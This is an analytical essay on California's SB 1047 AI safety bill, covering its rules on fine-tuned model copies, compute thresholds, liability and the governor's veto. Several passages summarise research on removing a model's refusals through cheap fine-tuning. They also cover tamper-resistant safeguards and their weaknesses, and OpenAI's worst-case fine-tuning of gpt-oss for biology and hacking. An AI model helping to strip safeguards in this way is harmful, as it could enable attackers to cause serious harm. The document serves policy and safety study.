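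The California Legislature's draft of 5 June excluded any model fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original. This ended the first developer's responsibility for the modified model without clearly passing it to anyone else. The draft defined a covered model by the computing power used to train it, but did not specify whether a fine-tuned model's total included the original training.

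Two weeks later the Assembly privacy committee replaced the percentage with a fixed figure of 3×10^25 operations. It also filled the gap by treating anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least that much computing power as the developer of a new covered model. In August, legislators added the $10 million condition.

| Text in 2024 | Fine-tuned copies the original developer answered for | Who answered for copies with more fine-tuning |
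|---|---|---|
| February | All of them | The original developer |
| 5 June | Those fine-tuned with up to 25 percent of the original computing power | Unclear |
| 20 June | Those fine-tuned with less than 3×10^25 operations | The person who fine-tuned the copy |
| August, and as passed | Disputed, because of the $10 million condition | The person who fine-tuned the copy, if it also cost more than $10 million |

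SB 1047's fixed cut-off of 3×10^25 operations was 30 percent of the computing power needed to train the smallest covered model, but only 3 percent of what a model ten times larger would need. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimated that additional training measurably improves a model's general ability once it reaches about 14.4 percent of the original computing power, and they suggested 15 percent as a legal cut-off. By that measure, SB 1047's cut-off was too high for models just large enough to be covered, because the first developer would have remained responsible for some copies that had become measurably more capable. It was too low for much larger models, because a person could have become a "developer" after barely changing a model's general ability.

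But the main worry with modified copies is that one may lose its refusals or gain a dangerous skill, even if it is no better at anything else. Pistillo and Villalobos note that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 percent as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Almost any ordinary fine-tuning job would have fallen below all of the bill's cut-offs.

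### The $10 million puzzle

The California Legislature's official print of the final bill lists four kinds of covered model derivative. Three are simple: an unmodified copy, a copy modified in ways unrelated to fine-tuning, and a copy combined with other software. The other is a copy fine-tuned with computing power "not exceeding" 3×10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million.

Read literally, the bill's definition of a derivative covers a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used no more than 3×10^25 operations. The bill's main thresholds imply a price of $100 million for 10^26 operations, so 3×10^25 operations would cost $30 million. At that price, the definition covers only fine-tuning that costs between $10 million and $30 million, which hardly anyone does. An unmodified copy would be a derivative, but a copy fine-tuned for $500 would not.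 If 3×10^25 operations came to cost less than $10 million, no fine-tuned copy could meet both conditions.

The $10 million condition in the definition of a derivative was probably a drafting mistake. Legislators put the same condition into the definition of a new covered model, where it makes sense because it stops people with small budgets from counting as developers, but in the definition of a derivative it leaves nobody responsible for most fine-tuned copies. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model and mentions no minimum cost.

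Other readers could not agree on what the definition meant:

- The law firm Pillsbury included fine-tuned copies without mentioning a minimum cost.
- The legal blog Inside Global Tech reported that a fine-tuned derivative needed at least 3×10^25 operations and more than $10 million, which are the conditions for a new covered model.
- The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, treated a fine-tuned copy as a derivative until it reached 3×10^25 operations.
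- Pistillo and Villalobos included the $10 million condition when they summarised the definition, but left it out when they applied it.

A developer would have been unwise to rely on the literal reading. The bill calls a fine-tuned copy "a copy of a covered model", so a cheaply altered copy running inside a chat program might still have counted as a copy "combined with other software". The ban on release also covered the risk that the original model would "materially enable" a critical harm, and publishing a model that anyone could make dangerous for $500 might count as doing so.

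### Which duties covered copies outside the developer's control

The final text limited some duties, including cybersecurity, shutdown and the reporting of safety incidents, to derivatives "controlled by the developer". A company that had published its weights would therefore not have had to watch for incidents on other people's computers, a duty CalChamber had complained about in March.

Other duties had no such limit, according to AGORA's copy of the final text. The developer had to:

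- test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk, including whether somebody could use the model to modify itself or to build another covered model;
- take reasonable care to put safeguards in place that would prevent derivatives from causing or materially enabling a critical harm;
- take reasonable care, as far as reasonably possible, to make sure that people could trace a derivative's actions, and any critical harm that resulted, back to it;
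- withhold the model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm;
- describe every year the critical harms that derivatives might reasonably cause.

Tracing would have been difficult for an open-weight developer. A company that hosts its own model can record what users ask and what the model answers, but it has no such record for a copy on somebody else's machine. The words "to the extent reasonably possible" might have excused such a developer from doing much about this.

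The developer also had to re-evaluate its safeguards every year. A company that had published the weights could not have changed the copies already in circulation, so its only real chance to judge their risk correctly was before release.

### Harms that the bill excluded

SB 1047 also counted a harm as a "critical harm" only if the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled it.

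The sponsors' test was whether the attacker could have done the same damage without the developer's model. For modified copies, the answer would often depend on what other companies had published. Suppose an attacker fine-tunes a downloaded model on data he has gathered himself. If several other open-weight models would have served him equally well, the developer could argue that its release made no difference. The first company to publish a model that capable could not argue this, so it would have taken the greatest legal risk.

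The exclusion for public information replaced a broader one. The 5 June draft had covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. In its analysis of *SB 1047*, the Assembly privacy committee objected that this might excuse stabbings by an autonomous robot, because its creator could just as easily have used a knife. The committee narrowed the exclusion to harm from information that was publicly accessible elsewhere, but admitted that its wording did not deal with information that another advanced AI had put online.

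The final text solved that problem by counting only sources other than covered models and their derivatives. A developer could not have excused a modified copy's instructions for a weapon by showing that a rival's covered model gave the same ones. But it might have used the rival's model to argue that its own release had not caused the harm. The bill did not explain how a court should reconcile the rule on sources with the rule on causation.

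### The committee's token example

The privacy committee used OpenAI's guidance to compare about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning with GPT-4's reported 13 trillion tokens of training. The same comparison works in operations and dollars. Assume that a developer trains a model at the bill's threshold on as much text as GPT-4 reportedly used, and that a token takes about as much computing power in fine-tuning as in the original training:

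200,000 ÷ 13 trillion ≈ 1.5 × 10^-8

10^26 operations × 1.5 × 10^-8 ≈ 1.5 × 10^18 operations

$100 million × 1.5 × 10^-8 ≈ $1.50

The fine-tuning would use about one 20-millionth of the 3×10^25 operations at which responsibility passed from the original developer to someone else. Even running through the examples several times would cost only a few dollars. The committee therefore doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of every modified copy.

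The example shows that a threshold based on computing power could not separate harmless changes from dangerous ones. If legislators had lowered the threshold enough to cover a $1.50 fine-tuning job, every hobbyist who fine-tuned a covered model would have become a developer required to hire auditors.

OpenAI's guidance was about when a model's behaviour starts to change, which could mean only a friendlier tone, so it does not show that $1.50 of fine-tuning can make a safe model dangerous. A little fine-tuning may be enough to stop a model refusing to use a dangerous ability it already has, but teaching it a new one takes more data, skill and money. The committee acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much fine-tuning would make a safe model unsafe.

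### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

The duty over modified copies would have been much easier to meet if developers could build safeguards that fine-tuning does not remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues) reported progress on this in August 2024, the month the legislature passed the bill. According to the paper, existing safeguards broke down after only a handful of fine-tuning steps (each step adjusts the model's weights once, after the model processes a small batch of examples), and some people considered the problem intractable.

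The researchers first gave a model an ordinary safeguard by training it either to refuse harmful requests or to lose its knowledge of subjects related to weapons. They then simulated fine-tuning attacks and adjusted the model's weights so that the attacks would fail, while trying to preserve its other abilities. A training objective similar to that of earlier researchers delayed the simulated attacker only for the first few steps, but a different objective held the attacker back throughout the attack.

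Tamirisa and colleagues tested the result against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, which varied in their data, settings and computing budgets. They measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity that tested related expertise without asking for anything hazardous. They reported that their safeguards resisted attacks lasting hundreds of steps and did far better than 12 other methods at a similar level of general ability.

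An attack of hundreds of steps is still small by the standards of SB 1047. The researchers gave 500 steps as an example of a reasonable limit on the attacker. If each step used 32 examples of the length the committee assumed, 500 steps would use about 33 million tokens and, on the same assumptions as before, cost roughly $250 for a model at the bill's threshold. A safeguard that survived such an attack would stop casual users, but the original developer could also have had to answer for copies made by people with thousands or millions of dollars to spend.

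The tests also did not include attackers who get around a safeguard through clever questions, without changing the weights. The researchers chose the attacks themselves, and some of those attacks had broken earlier versions of their method, so an attack they had not thought of might break the final one. Qi, Wei and colleagues examined safeguards of this kind later in 2024 and warned that they can easily seem more durable than they are. In May 2026, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reported that the problem remained.

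Several members of Tamirisa's team, including Dan Hendrycks, worked at the Center for AI Safety, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund was one of SB 1047's sponsors. The team therefore had some interest in showing that developers could protect modified copies. But its description of earlier safeguards supports the bill's critics, because it means developers had no robust way to do this for most of the debate.

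Like the sponsors, the paper appeals to existing negligence law. It argues that a developer may already be breaching its duty of reasonable care if malicious people can easily adapt its models to cause critical harm. If courts agreed, SB 1047's duty over modified copies would have been less new than its opponents thought, and the veto would not have freed open-weight developers from that duty.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes protecting a model earlier, by filtering the text used in its original training. A model not trained on a dangerous subject has no hidden knowledge of it for an attacker to uncover, so the attacker must supply that knowledge. This should make tampering harder, but an attacker who has the missing documents could fine-tune the model on them or include them with a question. Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous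 viruses and still have a useful general model, but leaving out material on hacking could also make the model worse at repairing software, which requires the same skills.

### Estimating the worst case before release

A developer that cannot stop people from altering its model can still try to find out how dangerous the altered copies might be. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, the company fine-tuned the model to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

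They noted that developers of recent open-weight models had estimated possible harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests. That rate is a poor guide to the harm possible from copies that no longer refuse. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) likewise found no sign in public disclosures that the leading open-weight developers rigorously tested their models with the safeguards removed.

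Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good infrastructure and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but could not build a similar model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they trained the model further until it refused almost no unsafe requests, without harming its general abilities. They also trained it on specialist biology material with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking challenges.

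"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" compared a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, with o3, which OpenAI kept on its own servers and had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of four biology tests and lower on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a rival open-weight model, with web browsing. It was worse than o3 at hacking.

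OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available from open-weight models, but would not advance them much. This finding contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

This is good evidence that a large developer could estimate the danger of modified copies. OpenAI's imagined attacker had a seven-figure budget, so a developer that spent as much on its own test would have added 1 to 10 percent to the $100 million cost of the smallest covered model. Because the attack would have cost less than $10 million, the copy it produced would not have been a derivative through fine-tuning on a literal reading of SB 1047, although OpenAI treated it as a realistic worst case.

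The estimate itself is less certain. OpenAI judged its own model against its own threshold, using tests that only approximate real attacks. It did not fine-tune rival open-weight models in the same way, so it probably underestimated them and overstated how much gpt-oss added. The published weights also stay available, and attackers may later have better methods, tools and data than OpenAI had in 2025. A careful developer would have to leave some margin for improvements it cannot foresee.

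OpenAI's emphasis on what a release adds can also obscure how risk accumulates across releases. If every company publishes a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, while the models available to attackers become steadily more dangerous. SB 1047 might have encouraged the same reasoning by excluding harms that the developer had not materially enabled.

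The experiment gave a discouraging result on data filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training text and roughly halved several biology datasets, but gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model whose biology data had not been cut in this way. More thorough filtering might work better, since halving some datasets is a mild measure.

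### What reasonable care would have required

SB 1047 would have required a developer to estimate the danger of modified copies. The final text required developers to describe in detail how their tests assessed the risks of later modification, and OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is an example of how to do that. A developer that tested only the version with its refusals intact would have struggled to persuade a court that it had been careful.

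Reasonable care would not have required a developer to make every copy safe. A company is not careless for failing to use a safeguard that does not exist, and no method described here has been shown to withstand a well-funded attacker. The developer might still have had to use imperfect protections if they worked reasonably well and did not cost too much. For example, filtering out the most dangerous biology papers could be worthwhile even if it stopped only some attackers.

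The committee was therefore right to doubt that a developer could guarantee the safety of modified copies. But the final text's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk mattered more for open-weight developers. A developer could have published weights with removable safeguards if its worst-case tests showed that modified copies would add little danger. It would have had to keep the weights on its own servers if the tests showed a serious danger and no safeguard would last.

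Open-weight developers therefore had good reason to fear that the bill would eventually stop them from publishing their most capable models. The timing would have depended on how quickly those models became dangerous. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was still below OpenAI's "High" level in 2025. A year later, GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run with its safeguards switched off. If OpenAI published that model's weights, anyone with enough hardware could try to approximate the version AISI tested. Under SB 1047, the company could hardly have defended that release by citing refusals that a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning might remove.

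## Whether companies could tell in advance if they were covered and compliant

A company deciding whether to pay for tests like the ones OpenAI ran on gpt-oss would first have had to know whether SB 1047 applied to it. It would also have wanted to know how much care was enough and what a mistake could cost. Investors said the bill left all three unclear.

### Working out whether the bill covered a model

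In *Senate Bill 1047*, Andreessen Horowitz's letter of 2 August 2024, Jaikumar Ramaswamy wrote that it was "impractical to know" before training whether a model would be covered. By the date of the letter, a model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost to be covered.

A developer can estimate both figures beforehand. Engineers commonly multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and the result by six, to get the number of operations. By that rule a model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text needs about 10^26. The cost then depends on how fast the chips work and what they rent for. Suppose that each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, after allowing for time lost waiting for data:

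10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

69 million chip-hours × $2.00 ≈ $139 million (covered)

69 million chip-hours × $1.40 ≈ $97 million (not covered)

The speed and prices are illustrative. On these assumptions, the bill would cover a model only if the rental price were above $1.44 an hour, so a modest fall in rental prices could leave a model uncovered.

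A company has to make these estimates for its own budget anyway, since using 69 million chip-hours means running 30,000 chips for more than three months. Ramaswamy's objection therefore fails for most models, but it has some force for those near the thresholds. The bill did not specify whether "average market price" meant long contracts or short rentals, whose prices can differ a good deal, though it accepted the developer's reasonable assessment. A developer that planned to stop training at 9×10^25 operations but continued could also have crossed the compute threshold without having performed the duties due before training. It could have avoided this by capping the run or by complying from the start.

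The objection was much stronger against the March draft, which also covered models that the developer could expect to match, on "commonly used" benchmarks, the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) found this unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. A company would also have had to predict its model's scores before training. Wiener told the committee that computing power predicts average performance fairly well but performance on any one task less reliably.

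It was also unclear whether the bill covered developers outside California. Wiener maintained that it applied to any developer doing business in the state. Ramaswamy pointed out that the text did not require a developer to do business in California or have any other connection with it. The final text, as copied by AGORA, did not add such a requirement. A court would probably have set some limit, but a developer in Texas or France could not have learned what it was by reading the bill.

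Y Combinator feared that the bill's definition of artificial intelligence might cover ordinary software such as Google's search algorithm. Wiener's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) answered that the thresholds excluded such software. He was right, because a broad definition does little harm when a program must also cost $100 million to train before the bill covers it.

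### Whether the bill could have caught start-ups

Wiener told both firms that start-ups were not covered. Ramaswamy replied that even early-stage AI companies had training costs that "routinely exceed" $100 million. His evidence was that many of them had raised well over that amount from investors. But a start-up's funding may also pay for salaries, data, failed experiments and several generations of models, while the bill counted only the computing power used to train one model. A young company with a billion dollars could still have trained a covered model, so Wiener's assurance was too sweeping. The four professors who supported the bill were more accurate in saying that it excluded all but the largest start-ups.

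Ramaswamy also objected that the July text covered fine-tuning with at least 3×10^25 operations, regardless of cost. That much fine-tuning would have cost about $42 million at $2 a chip-hour, which few start-ups would spend on adapting someone else's model. The $10 million minimum that legislators added in August would have exempted any of this fine-tuning only if the price of a chip-hour had fallen below about 48 cents.

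He claimed that at least three models, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4, already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold. He was mistaken, because those models had used that much computing power in their original training. The threshold applied only to fine-tuning a covered model, and no covered models existed.

He was also wrong to say that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. After the June amendments, the main duties fell on developers, and a start-up that made small changes to a downloaded model did not count as a developer.

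Ramaswamy's strongest argument was a comparison with the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of "supercomputers" using a limit on computing speed that a modern smartphone would exceed. He expected that, as computing became cheaper, SB 1047's thresholds would similarly catch more and more start-ups. That could well have happened under a threshold based only on operations. But with a fixed dollar minimum, cheaper computing removes models from the law's coverage, because a developer has to train a larger model to spend the same amount.

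### What the state could have changed from 2027

From 2027 the Government Operations Agency could have changed the number of operations that made a model subject to the bill. Ramaswamy, writing when the bill still gave this power to the proposed Frontier Model Division, complained of "unchecked discretion". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) called the discretion "considerably constrained". The regulator would have had to follow scientific evidence and widely accepted standards, and only the legislature could have changed the $100 million minimum, apart from adjustments for inflation.

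The committee's point about the dollar minimum is more important. The table uses the same chip speed as before and assumes the agency had lowered the threshold to 10^25 operations.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Smallest covered model at the original threshold | Smallest covered model if the agency lowered the threshold to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | Just over 10^26 operations | 7.2×10^25 |
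| $1.40 | $97 million | 1.03×10^26 | 1.03×10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.44×10^26 | 1.44×10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9×10^26 | 2.9×10^26 |

Once the price had fallen below $1.44, lowering the threshold would not have covered any more models. The agency could have exempted models by raising the threshold, but it had little power to extend the bill to smaller companies. The committee recognized that if models trained with 10^26 operations proved dangerous after their cost had dropped below $100 million, the legislature would have to act.

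The bill did not specify what would happen if the agency set a new threshold that covered a model its developer had already trained. The developer could have tested the model and written a safety plan, but only after training. SB 53 later paired the 10^26 threshold with a company's annual revenue, which is easier to establish than the market price of computing.

### How a court would have judged reasonable care

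A company that knew the bill covered its model would still have had to decide how careful to be. California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care". In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the usual weighing of risk against burden as a formula. A careful person takes a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

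B < P × L

Suppose a filter costs $2 million and would reduce the chance of a $500 million disaster by 1 percentage point. The expected saving is $5 million, so leaving the filter out would be careless. If the filter reduced the chance by only 0.1 percentage points, the expected saving would be $500,000, and a careful company could do without it. Courts rarely do this calculation, but it shows the difficulty for AI developers, who know what a filter costs but may have no good way to tell which of these reductions is closer to the truth.

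SB 1047's final text named four considerations for judging a developer's care, and made them "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol and its implementation were worse than, similar to or better than those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented, tested for and managed the risk of critical harm.

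Comparing a company with its competitors is circular when the industry has no settled practice. If three companies build comparable models and each copies the other two, all three will look careful even if their precautions are weak. The first company to reach a new level of capability would have nobody to copy. Published protocols would have helped with comparisons, but developers could have redacted details to protect public safety or trade secrets.

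Negligence law avoids this circularity by allowing courts to find a whole industry careless. In 1932 Hand's court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios and had missed the weather warnings, even though most tug owners did not supply radios. A court applying SB 1047 could likewise have decided that every leading developer's plan was inadequate, so a company could not have protected itself by matching its rivals.

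Official guidance might have reduced the doubt. The March version of the bill required developers to "incorporate" all relevant guidance and industry best practices. Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he had deliberately left that category open because the field was changing. The committee accepted that reasonableness was a common legal standard but worried that too many of the bill's definitions used it. The final text required developers only to "consider" guidance, and the state had until 1 January 2027 to issue its own. Penalties could apply to violations from 1 January 2026, so companies might have faced them for a year before the state issued any guidance.

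Supporters replied that other industries already had to meet the bill's standard of reasonable care. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that it was the most common standard in tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. Wiener added that anyone harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer, whatever the model's size.

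Andreessen Horowitz disputed this. Ramaswamy argued that a contract usually governs the use of software, and cited a 2022 California Supreme Court decision to show that, when one does, courts bar negligence claims for purely financial losses. That rule limits existing liability, but it has little bearing on mass casualties or on victims who never had a contract with the developer. He had a point that SB 1047 would have closed off a common way of managing risk, because its final text voided any contract term that shifted liability under the bill to customers in exchange for access to a product.

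The comparison with other industries is also weaker than it sounds. Doctors, engineers and their insurers can consult long records of accidents and court decisions, while the first AI developers sued under SB 1047 would have been the test cases. Early car makers also sold cars without such records, but one badly made car could not do half a billion dollars of damage.

A developer could have known whether it was following its protocol, because SB 1047 required the protocol to be clear enough for an outsider to check compliance, but it could not have been sure that a court would find the protocol good enough.

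### The claim that founders could go to jail

The March draft of SB 1047 required a developer that judged a model safe before training to certify that judgement under penalty of perjury. CalChamber objected in April that the certainty required was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". By July, the perjury clause applied to an annual certification in which a company officer had to describe the critical harms a model might reasonably cause and assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them.

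Wiener called Y Combinator's warning about jail "categorically false", because an honest mistake is not perjury. Ramaswamy conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but stressed that the test in California was "willfulness". He argued that an officer would have to decide which remote dangers to mention and how to describe them, and might face prosecution for leaving one out. Lawyers would therefore advise listing every conceivable risk, which he thought would make the certifications less informative. He cited research on financial reporting in which analysts made worse decisions once companies disclosed more than a certain amount.

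The law mostly supports Wiener. Failing to foresee misuse was not a crime under any reasonable reading. California's penal code treats an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true as equivalent to a lie, so an officer who swore without qualification that a model was harmless would have been unwise. But the July clause called for an assessment of risk, which an officer could honestly present as an estimate.

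The Los Angeles Times reported that Wiener announced the removal of the perjury penalty on 15 August, and the California Legislature's next printed version of the bill is dated 19 August. Officers would instead have signed a "statement of compliance". According to Calvin, the amended bill created no new criminal liability, and dishonest statements would be dealt with under existing law on false documents. Ramaswamy's worry about long, defensive lists of risks still applied after the amendment, because the statement had to contain much the same assessments and a company could still be sued over its precautions.

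### Penalties, damages and court orders

Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that the August amendments seemed "more about optics than substance". He was speaking mainly for academics and open-source developers, who gained little, but the changes were substantial for companies worried about enforcement.

Earlier drafts let the Attorney General seek a civil penalty without showing harm, but allowed injunctions and orders to shut down or delete a model only in cases of harm or imminent danger. The final text instead limited penalties to violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, and it no longer expressly required harm or danger for an injunction. The harm needed for a penalty did not have to be a "critical harm", so a violation that injured one person could have been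 enough.

For a model that cost $200 million in computing power to train, the penalty caps of 10 and 30 percent meant at most $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for each later one. The March draft had based the caps on the whole cost of developing the model except labour, so the final basis was smaller and easier to calculate. A company could have worked out the maximum penalty for one violation before training began, but not how a court would count violations, and the bill set no limit on total penalties for developers.

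Damages, which had no cap, were the larger uncertainty. A failure that caused $500 million of damage could have cost the developer of that $200 million model 25 times the maximum first penalty, before any punitive damages. A company also could not safely put the risk in a subsidiary, because a court could hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to avoid paying.

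Before any harm occurred, the Attorney General could still have asked a court for an injunction or for declaratory relief, in which the court rules on what the law requires without ordering payment. Anthropic had wanted tighter limits on such early enforcement. Calvin answered that California courts grant injunctions only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury. A declaratory ruling might have helped companies by settling what reasonable care involved before a disaster, but the bill let only the Attorney General sue for one.

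Ramaswamy had also warned that start-ups could lose a model they depended on if the state forced its developer to shut it down. The August amendments deleted the express references to shutdown and deletion, but a court could still have granted any relief it considered appropriate. An order delaying a major release for several months might have cost a developer more than a $20 million penalty, and the state could have sought such an order before anyone was hurt.

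## The governor's veto and the expert report he commissioned

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Governor Newsom objected to the way SB 1047 chose which models to cover, and to the evidence behind it. The argument over the bill had mostly been about whether developers could shut models down, test them, answer for modified copies and know what reasonable care meant, but he based his veto on none of this. He did not claim that any of the duties was technically impossible, and he did not mention open-weight models.

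### The objections in the veto message

Newsom first objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power, although "smaller, specialized models" might be just as dangerous or more so. He also wrote that the bill ignored whether people would use a system in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted any law to rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He did not explain the phrase, but presumably meant a forecast, based on measurements, of how AI's abilities and risks would develop.

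Newsom accepted much of the supporters' case. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that companies must adopt safety protocols. He rejected one of OpenAI's main arguments, that the state had no role in national security risks, and said a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did not act.

Newsom's objection about use has the same weakness as the opponents' proposal to regulate uses instead of models. Both suit everyday harms better than the disasters SB 1047 addressed. Rules on particular uses suit harms such as disinformation, discrimination and lost jobs, which opponents complained the bill did nothing about (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024). But a general chatbot has no single use to regulate, because someone can plan a biological attack with the same chatbot that other people use for ordinary tasks.

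Astral Codex Ten, a blog that gave the supporters' side of the story from anonymous sources, considered a generous reading of Newsom's position. On this reading, the state could place most of the responsibility for safety on the company that adapts a general model for a specific use, such as a legal company adapting one for paralegal work. The blog objected that a terrorist group adapting a model would not comply with California's regulations.

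Newsom also complained that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. This was misleading because the main duties fell on the model's developer, not its users.

### Whether dangerous small models are a reason not to regulate large ones

Newsom's point that small models can be dangerous too counts against SB 1047 only with a further claim about the bill's effects. A state could regulate small models as well, and a law that covers large models does not in itself make small ones more dangerous, just as requiring inspections of large dams does not make small dams less safe.

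The governor claimed that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". People might have assumed that the state had AI under control and paid less attention to smaller models. This is possible, but he gave no evidence, and legislators could have reduced the risk by explaining what the bill did not cover.

A better version of Newsom's argument is that size might be such a poor guide to danger that the law would burden harmless models and miss harmful ones. In 2024, size was an imperfect but useful guide. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned on the day of the veto, attributed recent improvements in AI largely, though not entirely, to greater scale. New dangerous abilities were therefore likely to appear first in very large models and to reach smaller ones later, as training became more efficient.

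A law covering only the largest models would apply when a dangerous ability first appeared, before anyone had prepared for it, but would do less once cheaper models had the same ability. That limits the law's benefit, and a smaller benefit justifies less harm to innovation, which Newsom also mentioned. But it does not show that the benefit was too small to justify the harm, and Newsom did not try to estimate either.

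Hardly anyone in the debate had asked for SB 1047 to cover small models. CalChamber had said that a model's size was a poor guide to its danger, but used this to argue for regulating users. Wiener had added the $100 million minimum to reassure start-ups. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi therefore did not believe that Newsom found the bill insufficiently comprehensive. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047* thought the full message suggested that the bill's weakness was not Newsom's real objection. This reading is fairer, since Newsom spends most of the message arguing that the bill regulates the wrong thing.

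### What Newsom said and heard before the veto

On 17 September, 12 days before the veto, Newsom told a Salesforce conference in San Francisco that he was worried about the bill's "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", as Fortune (2024) reported. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) quotes him at the same event on California's lead in AI: "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that."

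The opponents' *Open Letter* had made similar points about open-source development and investment. An opponent's newsletter, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, celebrated the veto on those grounds. After the veto, CalChamber called for computer scientists to help write future rules "to ensure technological feasibility". Newsom had not given feasibility as a reason for the veto.

The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) gives the most detailed account of Newsom's deliberations. He told the paper that he had watched two leaders in the field argue about the bill backstage at an AI conference. He also said it was the kind of bill where the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were.

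Reporters established a good deal about who tried to persuade him:

- Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying California's government in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times. That total covered dozens of other policies too, and the period ended before the bill reached Newsom.
- More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to his earlier campaign against a recall vote, the paper found. One was Ron Conway, a San Francisco investor who opposed SB 1047.
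- Opponents hired lobbying firms whose principals included people with ties to Newsom, as the Politico reporters Jeremy White and Lara Korte wrote in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024). They noted that Conway had supported both Newsom and Wiener.
- Andreessen Horowitz employed Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant, as a lobbyist, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece.

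Supporters of the bill also lobbied Newsom. More than 125 people in the entertainment industry signed a letter asking him to approve it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. The bill's sponsors counted over 4,000 calls to his office in September and more than 7,000 signatures on a petition (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024)).

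Opponents had access to Newsom and worked hard to use it, but none of this evidence shows that their access decided the outcome. Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) blamed an industry pressure campaign, and thezvi blamed Newsom's presidential ambitions. Both were inferring his motives. His record that year was mixed. He also signed a law restricting "addictive feeds" for children over the objections of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress.

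Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, suggested a simpler explanation in KQED's *California Blinks*. Politicians who could not judge the bill's technical effects had heard many people in the industry call it dangerous, and a veto may have seemed the safer choice. This is also a guess, though it fits Newsom's remarks about being pulled both ways.

### How Wiener and the sponsors replied

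Wiener thought the veto message contradicted itself, since Newsom objected both that the bill "doesn't go far enough" and that it "goes too far". In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he added that he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while the bill could still be amended. He told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his own office during the bill's passage. The computing threshold had been in the text since the spring, so Newsom could have objected to it months earlier.

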